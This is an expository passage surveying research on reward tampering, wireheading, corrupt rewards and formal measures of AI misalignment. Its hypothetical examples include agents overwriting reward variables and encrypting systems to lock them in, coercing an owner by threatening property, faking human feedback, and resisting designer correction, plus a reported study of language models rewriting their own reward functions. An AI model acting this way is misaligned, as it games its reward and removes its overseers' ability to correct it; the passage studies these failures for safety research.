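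The method can find only the problems that the graph allows for. Someone who forgets that the robot can reach its camera will leave out the corresponding arrow and miss the problem. Everitt and Hutter also point out that the graph assumes the designer and the agent agree on what counts as a time step, an action and an observation, and that errors could arise if they don't.

### Three ways to supply the reward

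The graph depends on where the reward comes from, and Everitt and Hutter analyse three arrangements. In the simplest, engineers write or train a reward function before launch and never update it. Their example is an automated system administrator that monitors a computer network and installs security patches. Its reward function carefully balances the system's performance and integrity. The program finds that a variable in the computer's memory matches its reward almost perfectly, and that changing the variable raises the reward far beyond the normal range. It makes the change, then encrypts the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. The program bypassed the reward function, so no flaw in that function caused the failure.

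In another arrangement, a person gives the reward directly, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The signal is secure, but the button presses no longer express what the owner thinks of the robot's work. The graph for this case has nodes for the person and for what the person sees, and an agent can influence both. In 2017, a real agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it appeared to a human evaluator to be holding the object.

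The last arrangement combines the other two. While the agent is running, people provide data such as demonstrations or comparisons, and a separate component called a reward predictor learns a reward function from the data. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a city puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and residents submit their preferences through a website. While experimenting with the website, the AI discovers that it can submit preferences too. It approves all its own actions, including approving its own actions, and the residents' views count for less and less. The reward predictor may work as designed, but the data no longer comes from the residents.

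Everitt and Hutter consider this arrangement the most promising. The agent can consult an explicit reward function, which people can still correct. If the agent fools the reward predictor with a doctored camera image, new data from people can bring the reward back down. This protection fails once the agent also controls the data.

### Maximising the signal or applying the current function

The system administrator overwrote a variable because its utility function was the discounted total of its future reward signals:

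U = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Everitt and Hutter propose a different utility function. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan, and scores the predictions with the reward function it has now:

U = R(h₁) + γR(h₂) + γ²R(h₃) + …

Here R is the reward function at the time of the decision, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the predicted histories up to one step ahead, two steps ahead and beyond. Everitt and Hutter called this simulation optimisation in 2018 and later renamed it current-RF (reward function) optimisation. They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with what may be its first use, in a 2007 design for a program that can rewrite itself.

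Suppose the cleaning robot can reprogram its reward function as well as cover its camera. In this example, with invented numbers, the reward is 1 for an image with no dirt, 0.8 for one with a single speck and 0 for one of a dirty room. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward adds up to ten times its value. If we ignore setup time, the robot scores its plans as follows.

| Plan | Total future reward signal | Total score by the current function |
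|---|---|---|
| Clean, leaving one speck | 8 | 8 |
| Reprogram the reward function to give 1 for everything | 10 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the signal prefers both shortcuts to cleaning. A robot that applies its current reward function gains nothing from reprogramming that function or overwriting the reward signal, because it still scores images with the current function, which gives 0 to images of a dirty room. But it still gains from covering the camera, because that changes the image before the reward function processes it.

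Everitt and Hutter prove this in general terms. For an agent that maximises the signal, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, however the agent got it. For an agent that applies its current function, such a history is optimal only if the current function also gives that history the maximum. Penalties are therefore useful with the second kind of agent. The reward function takes the agent's actions as input, so the designer can make it give a score of 0 to any history in which the robot covers the camera. A penalty does not deter a capable signal maximiser, which can replace the function that contains the penalty.

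The designer still has to anticipate each trick with the camera, and the agent will act on any mistakes in the current function. The design also needs an agent that predicts the future and scores it in separate steps. Many reinforcement learning methods instead directly estimate how much reward each action will lead to. How to adapt the design to those methods was an open question in 2018.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in new tasks, although nobody had trained them to do so. They did this less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining them not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The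 review warns that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. The low rate suggests that these models were not consistently maximising the reward signal, since a consistent maximiser would have taken every such opportunity it recognised.

### Agents that foresee changes to their goals

An agent that scores predicted futures also has to predict its own later actions, and these will change if its utility function does. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways of evaluating a policy π at time t, using the agent's beliefs ξ:

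aware: E_ξ[U given do(π_t = π)]

unaware: E_ξ[U given do(π_t = π_{t+1} = … = π)]

An aware agent assumes only that it adopts the policy π now. It expects its later actions to serve a new utility function if its current one changes. An unaware agent calculates as if it will follow π forever, whatever happens to it.

The distinction goes back to Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

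- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it types the command and is perfectly satisfied from then on.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will keep playing as planned. It is indifferent to the command and might type it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that its altered self would have no reason to win at chess. It does not type the command.

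In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had already proved that an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition by proving that a realistic agent's actions remain optimal by its original utility function even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. But their theorem does not cover changes outside the agent, so a realistic chess player could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

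Awareness also protects less than it seems to, because an agent's utility function can differ from its reward function. If the utility function is the total future reward signal, an aware agent will keep valuing that total but will accept a new reward function that yields more reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend awareness mainly for agents that apply their current reward function.

Even then, an aware agent guards its reward function against a designer who wants to correct a mistake, as well as against hackers and accidents. An unaware agent permits the correction but is still not fully correctable, because it may have built helper agents that keep using the old reward function.

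Unaware agents are meta-misaligned because they have no desire to stay aligned. Everitt and Hutter consider this worse than most other accidents. A robot that breaks its own arm usually just stops being useful, while a robot with a corrupted utility function may work competently against its original purpose.

Meta-misalignment can be incompetence or a different preference, depending on why the agent fails to protect its goals. If a robot does not know that its software can change, its failure is a kind of incompetence, because telling it should make it more careful. But Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still evaluate its plans as an ignorant agent does. More information would not change this agent's behaviour, so it makes more sense to say that it is indifferent to whether its goals survive. A designer may even want this indifference,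 because it makes a faulty reward function easier to correct, and if so, "misalignment" is a poor name for it.

### Corrupt rewards

When a person supplies the reward, the agent has no current reward function to apply. It receives only the signal, and has to infer from it what the person values. The obvious method is to take a reward of 1 as proof that the situation has a true utility of 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent using this method values every action exactly as a signal maximiser does, including the action of rigging its own sensor.

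One proposed remedy is to allow an action only if the agent's prediction of the reward signal matches what it would predict if the signal reported the true utility. A chess agent that is still learning the rules may be unsure whether a position is a win, but almost certain that a rigged sensor will report one. Because these predictions differ, the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor. The remedy assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them, and this assumption is often false.

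Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop that assumption. Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process has a true reward function and, for each state, a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The two rewards may be equal in most states and differ in others. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The observed reward in the lagoon was high, but the true reward was zero. The model also covers software bugs, broken sensors, misread human behaviour and deliberate tampering.

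Everitt and colleagues don't assume that the true and observed rewards always differ by at most some small ε, because all their examples violate this assumption. A corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and no true reward. Tětek and colleagues do make this assumption for utilities in the result described earlier.

The paper's main impossibility result concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than a policy that knows the environment. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, no policy can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

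The proof pairs each possible world with a second one, replacing every true reward x with 1 − x and adjusting the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose a house robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower, where water may have short-circuited its sensor, and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one possible world, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 1 for cakes. In the second, it is 1 for the shower and 0 for cakes. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. If it spends n out of 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, its regret is n in the first world and 100 − n in the second. One of these is at least 50, which is half the worst possible regret of 100.

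Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the observed reward carries no information about the true one if every kind of corruption is possible. A more troubling theorem assumes that at most two states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, for any number n of states that might be corrupt, there are problems in which an agent's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is ten.

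The theorem applies both to agents that maximise the observed reward and to Bayesian agents that treat that reward only as evidence and maximise the expected true reward. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best, which may be a corrupt one. It never finds out, because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state. The 0.9 is a worst case, and an agent with good prior beliefs could do much better on average.

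The solution is to let the agent learn about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, the robot's owner might mention in the kitchen that standing in the shower is useless. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote, as long as it can observe that reward from more than 2q states. For q = 1, three states are enough. The agent can also learn the true reward by observing it from a single state that is known to be safe.

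This works when errors depend on where the agent is, as with a sensor that fails in the shower. It does not help if the owner is wrong about showers, because that error is the same wherever the agent is.

### From a number to incentives

In the 2021 version of their successor paper, Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, distinguish the intended reward function, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the implemented one, which produces the rewards the agent observes. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward, by tampering with either the implemented reward function or the information that function receives. Exploiting a badly written function without changing anything, as the boat did, is not reward tampering.

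The paper defines an intended and an observed reward for each step. One could subtract them to measure misalignment, but the paper instead examines whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning a way for the agent to get more reward. It uses diagrams that mark the agent's decisions and its rewards. Changing something can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows runs from a decision through that thing to a reward. A path does not prove that the goal exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

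Their main example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

p × (diamonds in the goal area) + q × (rocks in the goal area)

where p and q are each 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are p = 1 and q = −1, but the implemented function starts with the opposite values. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both. Two other tiles let the agent flip p and q itself. The paper works out what the optimal version of each design would do.

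| Design | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward signal | Sets both p and q to 1 | Gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Applies its current function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and the two tiles | Gathers rocks |
| Applies its current function and ignores changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor flips p or q | Gathers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended function | Visits the user as soon as possible | Gathers diamonds |
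| Applies the function that the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the user's correction | Gathers diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes gets the right result partly because of the layout. It starts with a wall on one side and the user's tile directly below it, so its path to the rocks crosses the user's tile. It has no reason to make a detour to the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks. Such an agent can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and removing them after a correction.

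These conclusions depend on assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. If it does reveal something, an agent that foresees changes might alter its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

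The current-function design left another route open, which a second grid illustrates. There, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. One solution, taken from Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. A cleaning robot that covers its camera still believes that the room is dirty, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has seen enough to form accurate ones.

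An agent with no incentive to tamper can still be badly misaligned. Suppose someone removed the user and the two tiles from the first grid, so that p stayed at −1 and q at 1. The agent would have nothing to tamper with, and the diagram would show no problem. But the agent would still push rocks into the goal area, and each rock would add 1 to the observed reward and subtract 1 from the intended reward at every step.

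## Misalignment measured by the designer's loss

Counting the intended reward that the designer loses for each rock doesn't require putting two utility functions on one scale, or even knowing what the agent is pursuing. Several researchers study misalignment this way, by the harm it does to the people the agent works for.

### Regret

Regret is the true utility lost by following a given policy instead of the best available one. For a policy π,

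regret(π) = max E[D | π′] − E[D | π]

where D is the designer's utility function and the maximum is over every policy π′ that the agent could follow. In the camera example, the best policy is to clean, which is worth 1. Covering the camera is worth −1, so its regret is 2. This is the whole available range, because the robot can do nothing worse. Doing nothing has a regret of 1, and cleaning nine times out of ten and covering the camera the tenth time has a regret of 0.2.

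Regret needs no reference distribution because its formula does not include the agent's utility function. Its unit is still arbitrary, but dividing by the range between the best and worst policies removes it, and the robot that covers its camera then scores 1, the maximum. Regret is also an exact shortfall, whereas Everitt and Hutter's Proposition 4 gives only a lower bound on the true value. An agent that bets on the fair coin has high misalignment on their measure but no regret, because betting is also the designer's best policy.

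But regret depends on what the agent can do. If the robot can't reach the camera, it cleans and has a regret of 0, even though its proxy is just as faulty. To calculate regret, the designer also has to know how good the best available policy is, which is often unrealistic, so some definitions use another benchmark. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) uses an "alignment verifier", a function that labels each possible sequence of events as aligned with human interests or not. An agent's behaviour is δ-aligned if the chance of an unaligned sequence is at most δ. The strictest version of the definition requires that no optimum of the reward function leads to catastrophe, but it allows any smaller loss.

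### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied what a person (the principal) loses when someone else (the agent) acts for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this framework to AI. They call an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, including the designer, users and other people the system affects. Misalignment under this definition is the difference between the two functions, and the loss results from that difference.

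A complete contingent contract would prevent the loss by specifying the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but people can rarely write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out that the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for such gaps with reasons for faulty reward functions.

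| Contracts | Reward functions |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every contingency | Designers can't either, so the agent causes side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Courts can't verify some facts | Known techniques can't implement some rewards |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |

They conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. The best one may leave out something the designer wants and can easily measure, because rewarding it can increase the designer's loss. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying teachers for test scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so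 a school might pay a fixed salary instead. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive better with a weaker reward for speed if its reward for accommodating other drivers is unreliable.

The analogy is imperfect because a human agent starts with interests of their own, while an AI's goal comes from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the reward function differs from what people want. Law and custom also fill gaps in human contracts. Suppose someone is paid for each box they carry across a room, and a vase appears in their path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but they walk around it because law and custom imply a penalty for breaking the vase. A robot with the same terms ignores the vase. A general rule against disturbing things would not solve this, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes hold medical equipment that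 patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems consult such outside norms.

### What the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out how much a designer can lose when the reward function leaves out things the designer cares about. Their model describes the world with L numbers, one for each attribute people care about, and more of any attribute is always better. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy reward function depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot raises this reward as far as resources allow.

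Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes' values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers' utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below 0, the proxy is highest when those two are each about 7.1 and the others are 0. The designers' utility is then about 14.1, so the regret is about 5.9.

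The unmentioned attributes fall even though the proxy does not directly reward lowering them. If the robot settled in a state where well-being was still above its floor, it could lower well-being a little to free some attention, then use that attention to raise revenue. This would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this argument to prove that if the robot settles at all, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor.

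This need not be bad for the designer. If revenue and well-being add up to at most 10 and utility is their plain sum, a robot that maximises revenue ends with a total of 10, the best possible, because each unit of lost well-being buys a unit of revenue. For the loss to be severe, trade-offs have to get worse as they go further. Suppose that the limit is the same but the utility of revenue r and well-being w is

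U = −2⁻ʳ − 2⁻ʷ

Each unit taken from an attribute now costs twice as much as the one before. The best outcome is 5 for each, with a utility of −0.06. If the robot maximises revenue, the result depends on the floor for well-being:

| Floor for well-being | Final revenue | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −32 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,024 |

The main theorem generalises this pattern. It assumes that utility, the proxy and resource use are all continuous, that utility and resource use rise with every attribute, and that the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions. It also requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Then for any level of utility, however low, and any proxy that omits at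 least one attribute, the robot eventually pushes utility down to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because when it fails, as with the plain sum, some incomplete proxy lets the robot optimise without such a loss.

The theorem applies to any choice of attributes and any optimisation method, but only when the proxy never changes and the robot may alter anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax both assumptions and add conditions that rule out increasing returns.

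Limiting the robot's impact works if the robot leaves all unmentioned attributes unchanged. With well-being fixed at 5, the robot in the example raises revenue to 5 and stops at the best outcome. In general, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. However, it is difficult to tell a robot to leave many attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

The designer can instead update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful robot could destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an attribute missing from the proxy only to gain more of one the proxy includes. The designer should include the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. If revenue starts at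 0 and well-being at 10, including revenue helps until both reach 5, and then the designer must intervene. The robot must neither change the world faster than people can react nor stop them from changing its proxy.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the proxy includes only the attributes that add the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. But to choose these attributes, the designer must know how much every attribute matters at that step, including those too hard to put into a proxy in advance.

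### Means treated as ends

A reward function can also cause a large loss by including too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she chooses them for her health and dislikes the taste, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that wrongly infers she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them instead.

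Their mathematical example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and matters only as a way to reach the terminal goal, which has a reward of M. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal or move to the terminal goal, and it always returns from the terminal goal to the common state.

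With ε = 0.1 and M = 100, an agent that always moves spends an average of ten steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. Each round takes an average of 12 steps and earns 0 − 1 + 100 = 99, so the average reward is 99/12 = 8.25 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning an average of −1 per step.

Suppose the agent learns its reward function from people who compare short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider what the final state will lead to, which is reasonable, since a person would rather see the agent one step from the prize than far away. If each clip is a single move, the method learns the value of each state, which is its reward plus the future advantage it gives. The results are as follows, on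 a scale where the common state is 0.

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 82.5 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 91.75 |

The learned function still ranks the terminal goal highest, but an agent that repeats the round trip earns (82.5 + 91.75)/12 ≈ 14.5 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 82.5 per step. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, and its true reward averages −1. The regret is 9.25, the whole available range, as it was for the robot that covered its camera.

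Theorem 3 in the paper gives the condition for this result:

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.12. The trip is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1, so the learned reward misleads the agent in nearly every case where the trip is worthwhile. The condition is harder to meet when the agent can return to the prize quickly. At ε = 0.9, M must exceed about 14, because frequent visits to the terminal goal then also earn a lot of learned reward.

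A much smaller confusion of means and ends can also make staying at the instrumental goal optimal. With ε = 0.1 and M = 100, a mixture of 88% true reward and 12% value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. Some distances between reward functions bound regret, but this example shows that a mostly correct proxy can still lead to the greatest possible loss for the designer.

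The theorems apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will not be exact mixtures of reward and value. They cite a similar case from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and its learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung. Finishing the level would have ended the game and the rewards, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist may keep prompting one-minute efforts and never cure anyone, because a cured patient provides no more reward.

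### Objectives that lead to catastrophe

Designers usually fix such faults once they notice them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies whether a designer could give a very capable agent a safe objective in advance. The paper covers fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent it studies knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy.

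The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best result to expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second benchmark, which the paper assumes is much worse, is the best result to expect from competently optimising an objective chosen without such information. For example, a superintelligent robot that optimised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

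The main theorem says how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))]

V is the threshold. B is the expected result of optimising the best uninformed objective, plus half a standard deviation. The expression in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Dividing by p is necessary because a given safe outcome may be impossible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

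With V = 0.5, B = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Halving B adds only about half a bit to the expression in brackets, so the bound becomes prohibitive only if B is extraordinarily close to zero or p is tiny. The paper suggests far larger numbers for a coding agent: terabytes to describe one outcome, and millions or billions of outcomes to cover. These are guesses about the world, not part of the proof.

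The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The paper argues that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable. If the agent could instead reach a group whenever any one of its many members was attainable, p would be higher and the bound lower.

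Under these conditions the danger comes from competence, since random behaviour is safe. The paper also proves that for any limit on information, some proxy within that limit improves on the best uninformed policy if the agent optimises it only weakly and stays close to uninformed behaviour. This result requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

### When to delegate to a misaligned agent

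Even a misaligned agent can be worth using if the alternative is worse. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares a robot's expected reward with that of a robot that always follows orders. The first robot can earn more only if it sometimes disobeys, because otherwise both earn the same reward.

Herrmann and colleagues compare delegating a decision to an agent with making it oneself. They consider the agent's values, its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which decisions it can face and which options it has). In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it has an expected payoff of 2, so she would open it. Bob learns one of the two values that are not in the box, so he knows more than Alice. But his interests differ from hers, because opening the box is worth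 either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability.

If the box is worth 4 more to Bob than to Alice, he always opens it, and she gets an average of 2. If it is worth 3 less to him, he opens it only when he has learned that −5 is not inside, and she gets an average of 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 1.92 to Alice on average, slightly less than deciding for herself. If Bob shared her interests, he would leave the box closed only after ruling out the 8, and she would get an average of 2.33.

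Greater reach can reverse the result. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can face only three kinds of box, while Bob can also face two better ones. If each kind is equally likely, Alice can expect 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through Bob. Even if Bob charged a fee of 1, which would create a conflict of interest, Alice would still gain by delegating. But greater reach can also make delegation worse if it exposes the agent to worse problems or gives it more harmful options.

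These comparisons apply to a particular range of decisions. The condition for delegating every possible decision is much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that doing so is rational only if Alice would come to share Bob's preferences between acts once she learned exactly what he believes and values. The theorem assumes that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and values and that the set of possible acts is sufficiently rich. A misaligned agent fails this test if Alice would still disagree with it on even one decision, but she may never need to delegate that decision.

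### Bad goals and lack of skill

The main objection to measuring misalignment by loss is that incompetence also causes loss. A robot that covers its camera because it falsely believes this removes dirt has no misalignment on Everitt and Hutter's measure, but it has a regret of 2, the same as a robot that covers the camera to get the proxy reward.

The two cases need different remedies. Hadfield-Menell contrasts fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot with recommendation systems that promote addictive or extremist content. Better computer vision could make the crashes less frequent, but the recommendation systems promote such content because they optimise engagement effectively. Greater capability therefore reduces failures of the first kind and makes the second kind worse, so a designer who knew only the size of the loss would not know whether more training would help.

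The reply is that the designer cares about the loss. Someone whose office is dirty gains nothing from learning that the robot's utility function matches their own. Alice has to weigh Bob's knowledge against his interests to decide whether to use him, so a measure that excluded his knowledge would not be enough. This is a good reason to use loss when deciding whether to deploy a system as it is, but a weaker reason to call the loss misalignment, because a robot too clumsy to reach its camera would count as aligned until its hardware improved.

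In simple cases one can divide the loss into a part due to the agent's ignorance and a part due to its different interests. If Bob knew what was in the box and shared Alice's interests, he would open it only for a 3 or an 8, which would be worth 3.67 to her on average. The actual Bob is worth 1.92 to her, a shortfall of 1.75. Of this, 1.33 is due to his ignorance, since a Bob who shared her interests but didn't know what was in the box would be worth 2.33. The remaining 0.42 is due to his different interests. This calculation is possible because the example specifies Bob's beliefs and utilities separately, whereas neither is written down for a trained neural network.

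## Misalignment as disagreement over which policies are better

We can compare how the designer's and the agent's reward functions rank the agent's policies, instead of measuring the designer's loss. A reward function's policy ordering is its ranking of all policies by expected total reward. If the two functions have the same policy ordering, every change of policy that raises the expected total reward under one also raises it under the other, whatever units the functions use. By this standard, an agent that bets on the fair coin is aligned with its designer, although its misalignment is high by Everitt and Hutter's measure.

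### Reward functions with the same ordering

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions have the same policy ordering in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the can-collecting robot gets 10 points per can instead of 1, and loses 30 instead of 3 when its battery dies, its best policy stays the same.

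Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a designer wants to guide a robot from a hall towards the kitchen, and gives the hall a potential of 0 and the kitchen doorway a potential of 5. With γ = 0.9, stepping into the doorway adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Stepping back into the hall gives a penalty of 5, discounted to 4.5 because it comes one step later. The robot therefore gains nothing by going back and forth. If the designer had only added a reward of 4.5 for entering the doorway, the robot could have collected it repeatedly.

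The same cancellation happens on every path. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that only the potential of the starting state remains in the total, and the policy does not affect where the agent starts. In a task that ends, the final states must have a potential of 0. This is why adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in an endless task, where it is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ), but can make a robot stay in a maze it could have left.

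The remaining change redistributes reward over the possible next states without altering the average. When the can-collecting robot searches on low battery, it has an 80% chance of a reward of 2 and a 20% chance of −3, for an average of 1. A second reward function that gives 1 in both cases ranks all policies the same way. But this depends on the transition probabilities, whereas potential shaping preserves the ordering in every environment. With a better battery that lasts 90% of the time, the average reward for searching rises to 1.5 under the original function but stays at 1 under the second. If waiting gives a reward of 1.2 and only the next reward counts, the robot should then search under the original function and wait under the second.

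Two utility functions that rank all policies the same way have the same best policies, but functions with the same best policies can rank the others differently. The less faulty proxy, which assigns 0.5 to covering the camera, is an example. Matching the best policies is enough if the agent is certain to find one of them. The rest of the ranking matters if the agent is still learning or cannot carry out the best policy.

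### Hackable pairs

A proxy might be safe without having exactly the same ordering as the true reward function, as long as it never gets a comparison backwards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy can give two policies the same expected total reward when the designer prefers one of them.

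The example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in brackets are the rewards for cleaning the three rooms, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

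The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe because it omits only one room. It undervalues a set of rooms by at most 1, and a truly better set is better by at least 1. The proxy may therefore score two sets equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse set higher. When a proxy omits two rooms, as [1, 0, 0] does, the error can be larger than the difference between the sets.

Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, simplification, in which the proxy replaces some of the true reward function's strict rankings with ties and otherwise keeps its ordering. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it only erases differences between rooms. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1] because it ranks the attic above the kitchen, while the true reward function ranks them equally.

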